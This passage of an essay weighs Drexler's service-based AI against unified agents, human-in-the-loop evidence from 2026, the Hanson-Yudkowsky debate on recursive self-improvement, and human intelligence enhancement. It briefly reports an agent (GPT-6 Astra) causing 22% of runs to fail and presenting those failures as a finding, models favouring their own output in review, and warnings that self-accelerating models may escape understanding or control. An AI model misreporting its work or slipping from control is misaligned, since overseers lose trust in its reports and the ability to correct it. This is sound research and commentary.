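The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler over several months and summed up his objections as a dilemma. Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on CAIS* that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but the less powerful each one is, the harder it is to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo's example was writing his own comments, which required him to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. A designer could let the modules learn how to divide the work, but people might then no longer know what each module does, and CAIS depends on that knowledge.

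Ngo also expected people to drop out of the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It might then merge its narrow systems into one and give that system an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others. This seems to me the most serious objection, because a series of reasonable business decisions could produce such a system without a breakthrough or a reckless programmer.

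Even so, Ngo thought it likely that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, took a similar view in his summary of the report. He expected services to arrive first because structured systems work sooner and need less computing power, but he expected a single system trained as a whole to overtake them at most tasks, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

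Drexler conceded part of this when he reviewed his report in 2023. He had expected specialized systems, but large language models provided translation, programming and medical answers with one general technology. He wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them despite their reduced value. He now recommended "open agencies", which resemble organizations more than individuals. In an open agency, some AI systems propose plans, others compete to find flaws in them, people choose, and agents with limited roles carry out the work. The AI systems can share the same general model, and safety depends on keeping the roles separate. This proposal addresses Ngo's point about general ability, but not his point about the executive whom the company no longer needs.

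### Agents on the market

Evidence from 2026 favors Gwern's view of what people want to buy. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, still failing most of the projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The index tests agents working alone, so it doesn't measure whether a client would do better with a professional who uses the same model.

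Ordinary customers can now buy agents too. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records and organizing calendars. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, up from its predecessor's 65.7% at about 75 minutes. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. These agents can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

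None of this refutes Drexler's claim about self-modifying agents with open-ended goals, because an agent that fills in a tax form performs a bounded service. He also expected separate specialized systems, but that prediction has held up less well, since the same model fills in the form and designs a circuit board.

Agents also blur the line between setting a goal and choosing the steps. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had early access to the model Fable 5.2. He asked it to make the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and without further guidance, it produced a video with a twist ending (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). He had formally set the goal, but the model had to decide what would count as impressive, which Engelbart would have expected the person to do.

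### Work that still needs people

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that the group could safely hand the task over. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

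A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that no model in a new group of six, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. An AI reviewer with this bias would pass work that a person would reject, which matters for anyone who hopes to speed up a process by having one AI check another.

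These results show that people are still needed at Epoch, but not that they will be needed for long. Hong and colleagues had to remove one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. They expect to hand over other tasks as models reach the standard. Until then, someone has to evaluate and repair each result, and the time this takes is the h in Amdahl's formula. If evaluation and repair take a fifth of the time the whole task used to take, the work becomes at most five times faster, even if the first draft is instant.

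Keeping a person in the process doesn't guarantee a better result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came mostly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations also tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments used older systems, but the pattern fits the history of chess, where people helped programs until the programs were clearly stronger.

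Weather forecasting seems to be going the same way. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found in September 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model had predicted the season's storm tracks better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by up to 30% five days ahead. The center's forecasters use AI models, so their own judgment apparently wasn't improving on the best advice they had about tracks. But the model still only displays a forecast, and officials decide whether to order an evacuation. In chess, whoever judges the moves best might as well play them, but an evacuation order also depends on how much disruption people will accept to avoid a given risk, which officials can't learn from a more accurate storm track.

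## Whether human ability can be raised fast enough

People stay useful in a process only as long as they can add something to what the machine does. Making people more capable can prolong that period. Engelbart planned to do this at an increasing rate, and in 2008 two writers on AI risk argued over why his plan had not succeeded.

### Bootstrapping

Engelbart wanted to start by augmenting computer programmers, and he gave nine reasons. Some were practical. A programmer can work on realistic problems alone, for example, and it is fairly easy to tell whether a program works. The ninth and most ambitious reason was that augmentation research itself needed a great deal of programming. The researchers would be "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong", so better tools for programmers would speed up the search for still better tools.

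Engelbart proposed giving a group of four to six people the freedom to get good at whatever programming their own research required. They would build quick, rough tools first, because even these would help them build the next ones. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, it would be time for more careful science. If the idea worked, one team would continue to improve the researchers' tools while another adapted the results for outsiders, who would also get a kit for making their own tools.

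Engelbart complained that most people who considered computers as aids to thought pictured only a "one-pass improvement", whereas he had a loop in mind. His imaginary typewriter would make richer files practical, and these would also lead to new concepts. With those concepts, the user could design procedures that had been too complicated before, including better ways of handling notes. Every turn of this loop depends on a person's understanding. Engelbart didn't estimate how much each improvement would contribute to the next, which is what the later argument was about.

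### The 2008 exchange over Engelbart

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, brought up Engelbart at the start of a blog debate with Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that has found tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

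Hanson wrote that Engelbart had come closest, of anyone he knew of, to trying the UberTool plan. Engelbart understood early that computers were unusually good for improving computer tools, knew in detail what those tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years, though Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart had never talked of taking over the world. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools didn't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson explained that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do what UberTool could not.

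Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped with the wrong part of the work. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the labor of writing goes into using the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%, because the hard part is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and a word processor does not help with that. Yudkowsky compared the result to running a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, on itself. The compiler may become 50% faster, but it gets no better at finding further improvements.

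He used the letter k, borrowed from nuclear physics, for the amount of further improvement that each improvement produces. If the first gain is g and k stays constant and below 1, the gains add up to:

total = g + gk + gk² + … = g / (1 − k)

If each gain leads to another k times as large, a k of 0.2 adds only a quarter to the original gain. A k of 0.9 multiplies the original gain by ten, and at 1 or above the total has no limit. In Yudkowsky's example, a 50% boost leads to another 10% and then 1%, which compound to about 67%. That is too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains. A laboratory also gets most of its progress from outside. If it produces only 1% of the advances it uses, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%.

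Hanson had already asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, "even at the task of creating better computer tools". Yudkowsky answered that even a 50% increase would not matter much unless it led to further increases. Hanson also wrote that he did not see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than teams of people using tools.

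Neither Engelbart nor Yudkowsky measured k. Yudkowsky's factor of ten was hypothetical, and he admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper. He also treated Engelbart's program as largely software, although Engelbart had counted on new methods and training as well. Still, Yudkowsky was right that a gain in output can leave the rate of improvement almost unchanged, and Engelbart had not shown that his loop would avoid this.

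Several readers objected that computing as a whole had done what Engelbart's laboratory could not. To design a modern chip, engineers need computers that run on the previous generation of chips. Yudkowsky accepted much of this, writing the next day that the computer revolution had "cascades and insights aplenty", but that no group or country had kept enough of them to itself to gain a lasting lead. This answers the UberTool scenario well but is a weak criticism of Engelbart, who wanted people outside his laboratory to use his tools and expected that getting people to adopt them might become the hardest problem.

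### What AI has done for programmers

Programmers did turn out to be among the first people whom AI made much more productive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The target was to double the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team has accepted. The company nearly reached it in the tenth month.

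The gain for each developer was about 12% when they first used AI, and it grew for months afterward. This fits Engelbart's view that a device is worth little until people change how they work, although the models also improved during that time. The company was a favorable case because it had many new projects and no limits on AI spending. In its older code, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

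Human reviewers could not keep up. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but this measure wouldn't detect working code that nobody at the company understands.

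*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted every kind of AI coding tool, including autonomous agents, made 180% more commits, or saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose, but their total use did not.

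Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by combining the code (X) with the human work that comes after it, such as review (H):

output = (a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight of the code, and ρ reflects how easily one input can replace the other. Their estimate, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, makes ρ equal to −3. For example, if both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, raising the code to 2.8 while human work stays the same raises output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. This is a stricter limit than Amdahl's law, which would allow output to double if human work took up half the time.

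The limit applies only while people do the later work. The company that He and colleagues studied avoided it partly by using AI for review as well.

### A loop with less human work in it

AI companies come closest to Engelbart's plan, because their programmers build the tool they program with. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). The 45-fold gain in the headline is in code contributed per engineer, so the gain in producing a finished model may be much smaller.

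Anthropic's figures on research are more informative. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that the company estimated Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from almost nothing in February. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved at least "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks under close direction. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models, so it is best treated as rough.

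Claude is also taking over some of the judgment. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, published by The Next Web, describes an internal experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Engelbart also wanted to automate some of these executive choices, but his aim was to give people more time to think about the problem.

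Yudkowsky's test was whether better tools speed up further improvement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The Next Web reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, found that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. That figure doesn't show how much of the faster progress came from AI helping with the research.

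By Anthropic's account, the feedback that Yudkowsky found missing in Engelbart's tools now exists. Faster research doesn't show that k has reached 1, because the pace could level off again. But Yudkowsky said it would be "a different story" if the tool were itself a mind and could automate more and more of the outside world's intellectual labor, and events are moving in that direction.

I think this resembles Engelbart's loop only in form. The tools do help people make tools, as he wanted, but his loop depended on people's growing understanding, whereas this one speeds up when people do less of the work. These figures don't show that Anthropic's researchers understand their models better than they did in February. According to Huamani, the company itself warned that models which accelerate their own development could become harder for people to understand or control.

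### Making people smarter

If people are the slow part of the loop, another option is cognitive enhancement, or raising a person's own mental ability. Engelbart expressly excluded this when he accepted the term "intelligence amplification", and he thought a person's effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited". He did allow that some experiments might use special drugs.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that no software yet developed could turn an average user into an Engelbart. To do that, someone would very probably have to "reach into the brain and rewire neural circuitry directly". In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, an essay from the same year, he said he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced people built a Friendly AI before anyone built any other kind of AI.

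In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares have since called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, which would allow time to enhance human intelligence first. They regard this as one of the more hopeful uses of the time. They argue that humanity may get only one attempt at aligning a superhuman AI, and that today's researchers can't reliably tell which of their ideas would fail, though much smarter people might be able to. Without the halt, enhancement would almost certainly come too late.

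Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, surveyed the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). They include selecting or editing embryos, editing genes in adult brains, connecting brains to computers or to one another, and grafting in new brain tissue. He favors the genetic methods used before birth. One advantage is that the gene variants already function in living people, so nobody has to work out how to design a better brain.

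### How much embryo selection could add

In the best-known estimate, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten would add about 11.5 IQ points on average. They assumed that the IQs a genetic test predicted for a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. Each additional embryo adds less, so choosing from 100 would gain only 18.8 points.

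The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are optimistic. A spread of 7.5 points requires a test that accounts for about half of the variation in IQ, far more than any test could in 2014. The calculation also depends on the best embryo becoming a child. If that pregnancy fails and the parents use the second-best embryo, the expected gain falls to about 7.5 points.

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos with the tests available in 2019 would gain about 2.5 IQ points. *The Guardian* reported in October 2024 that a US company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising customers more than six points from selecting the best of ten embryos. The company's figure is a sales claim, but the gain should increase as tests improve.

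These averages matter mainly because they affect the number of exceptional people. In a typical group of 10,000 children, about 13 would have an IQ above 145. If the spread stayed the same, raising everyone's IQ by 2.5 points would increase that number to about 23, and raising it by 11.5 points would increase it to about 128. This would be a large gain for science, but these people would be no smarter than some who already work on alignment, and Yudkowsky's plan seems to need people much smarter than that.

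Shulman and Bostrom discussed a stronger method in which scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combine them, and select again. They estimated that five rounds could add up to 65 IQ points, but warned of diminishing returns. Biologists have produced mouse pups from eggs grown from stem cells, but the method would require them to do this safely in humans over several rounds. Predictions based on living people might also fail for combinations of genes that nobody has had.

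Even if the method worked, a child conceived in 2027 would not be able to do research until around 2047. By comparison, Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

### Brain implants

An implant in an adult would avoid the 20-year wait, but the leading trials have tried to restore lost abilities. In a 2024 study by Nicholas Card and colleagues, an implant let a man with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, communicate at about 32 words per minute by attempting to speak. The system identified 97.5% of the words correctly. This is a great improvement for someone who can barely speak, but only about a fifth as fast as ordinary conversation. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in September 2025 that 12 people with severe paralysis had received its device.

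Results like these don't show whether an implant could make a healthy person reason better, because the implants read out what a person already intends to do or say. Yudkowsky's own argument against Engelbart implies that a faster connection to a computer would help little if the hard part of the work happens in the brain.

### Objections to halting AI and enhancing people

The most obvious objection to a halt of 20 years or more is that it would postpone whatever AI could do for medicine and science, and some people would die as a result. Yudkowsky answers that without one, everyone will probably die, so the strength of the objection depends on how likely one thinks that is. According to The Decoder, Anthropic favors making it possible to slow or halt work on the most advanced AI for a while so that alignment research could catch up, but a pause for that purpose might be far shorter than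 a childhood. Governments would also have to enforce a long halt while many people knew how to end it.

Unequal access is another concern. Fertility treatment is expensive, so wealthy families would probably benefit first and might pass on the advantage. Governments could pay for the procedure, as some already do for fertility treatment. A few hundred exceptional researchers might be enough for alignment alone, but then a very small group would make decisions that few others could check. The children would also be free to choose a career other than alignment research.

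Finally, enhanced people might speed up AI development instead of making it safer. Supporters can reply that smarter people would be better at seeing the danger, but the evidence for this is weak. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, and they disagree sharply about whether AI threatens humanity. The better reply is that a halt would prevent enhanced people from building dangerous AI while it lasted. If it broke down after 20 years, however, AI companies could hire them.
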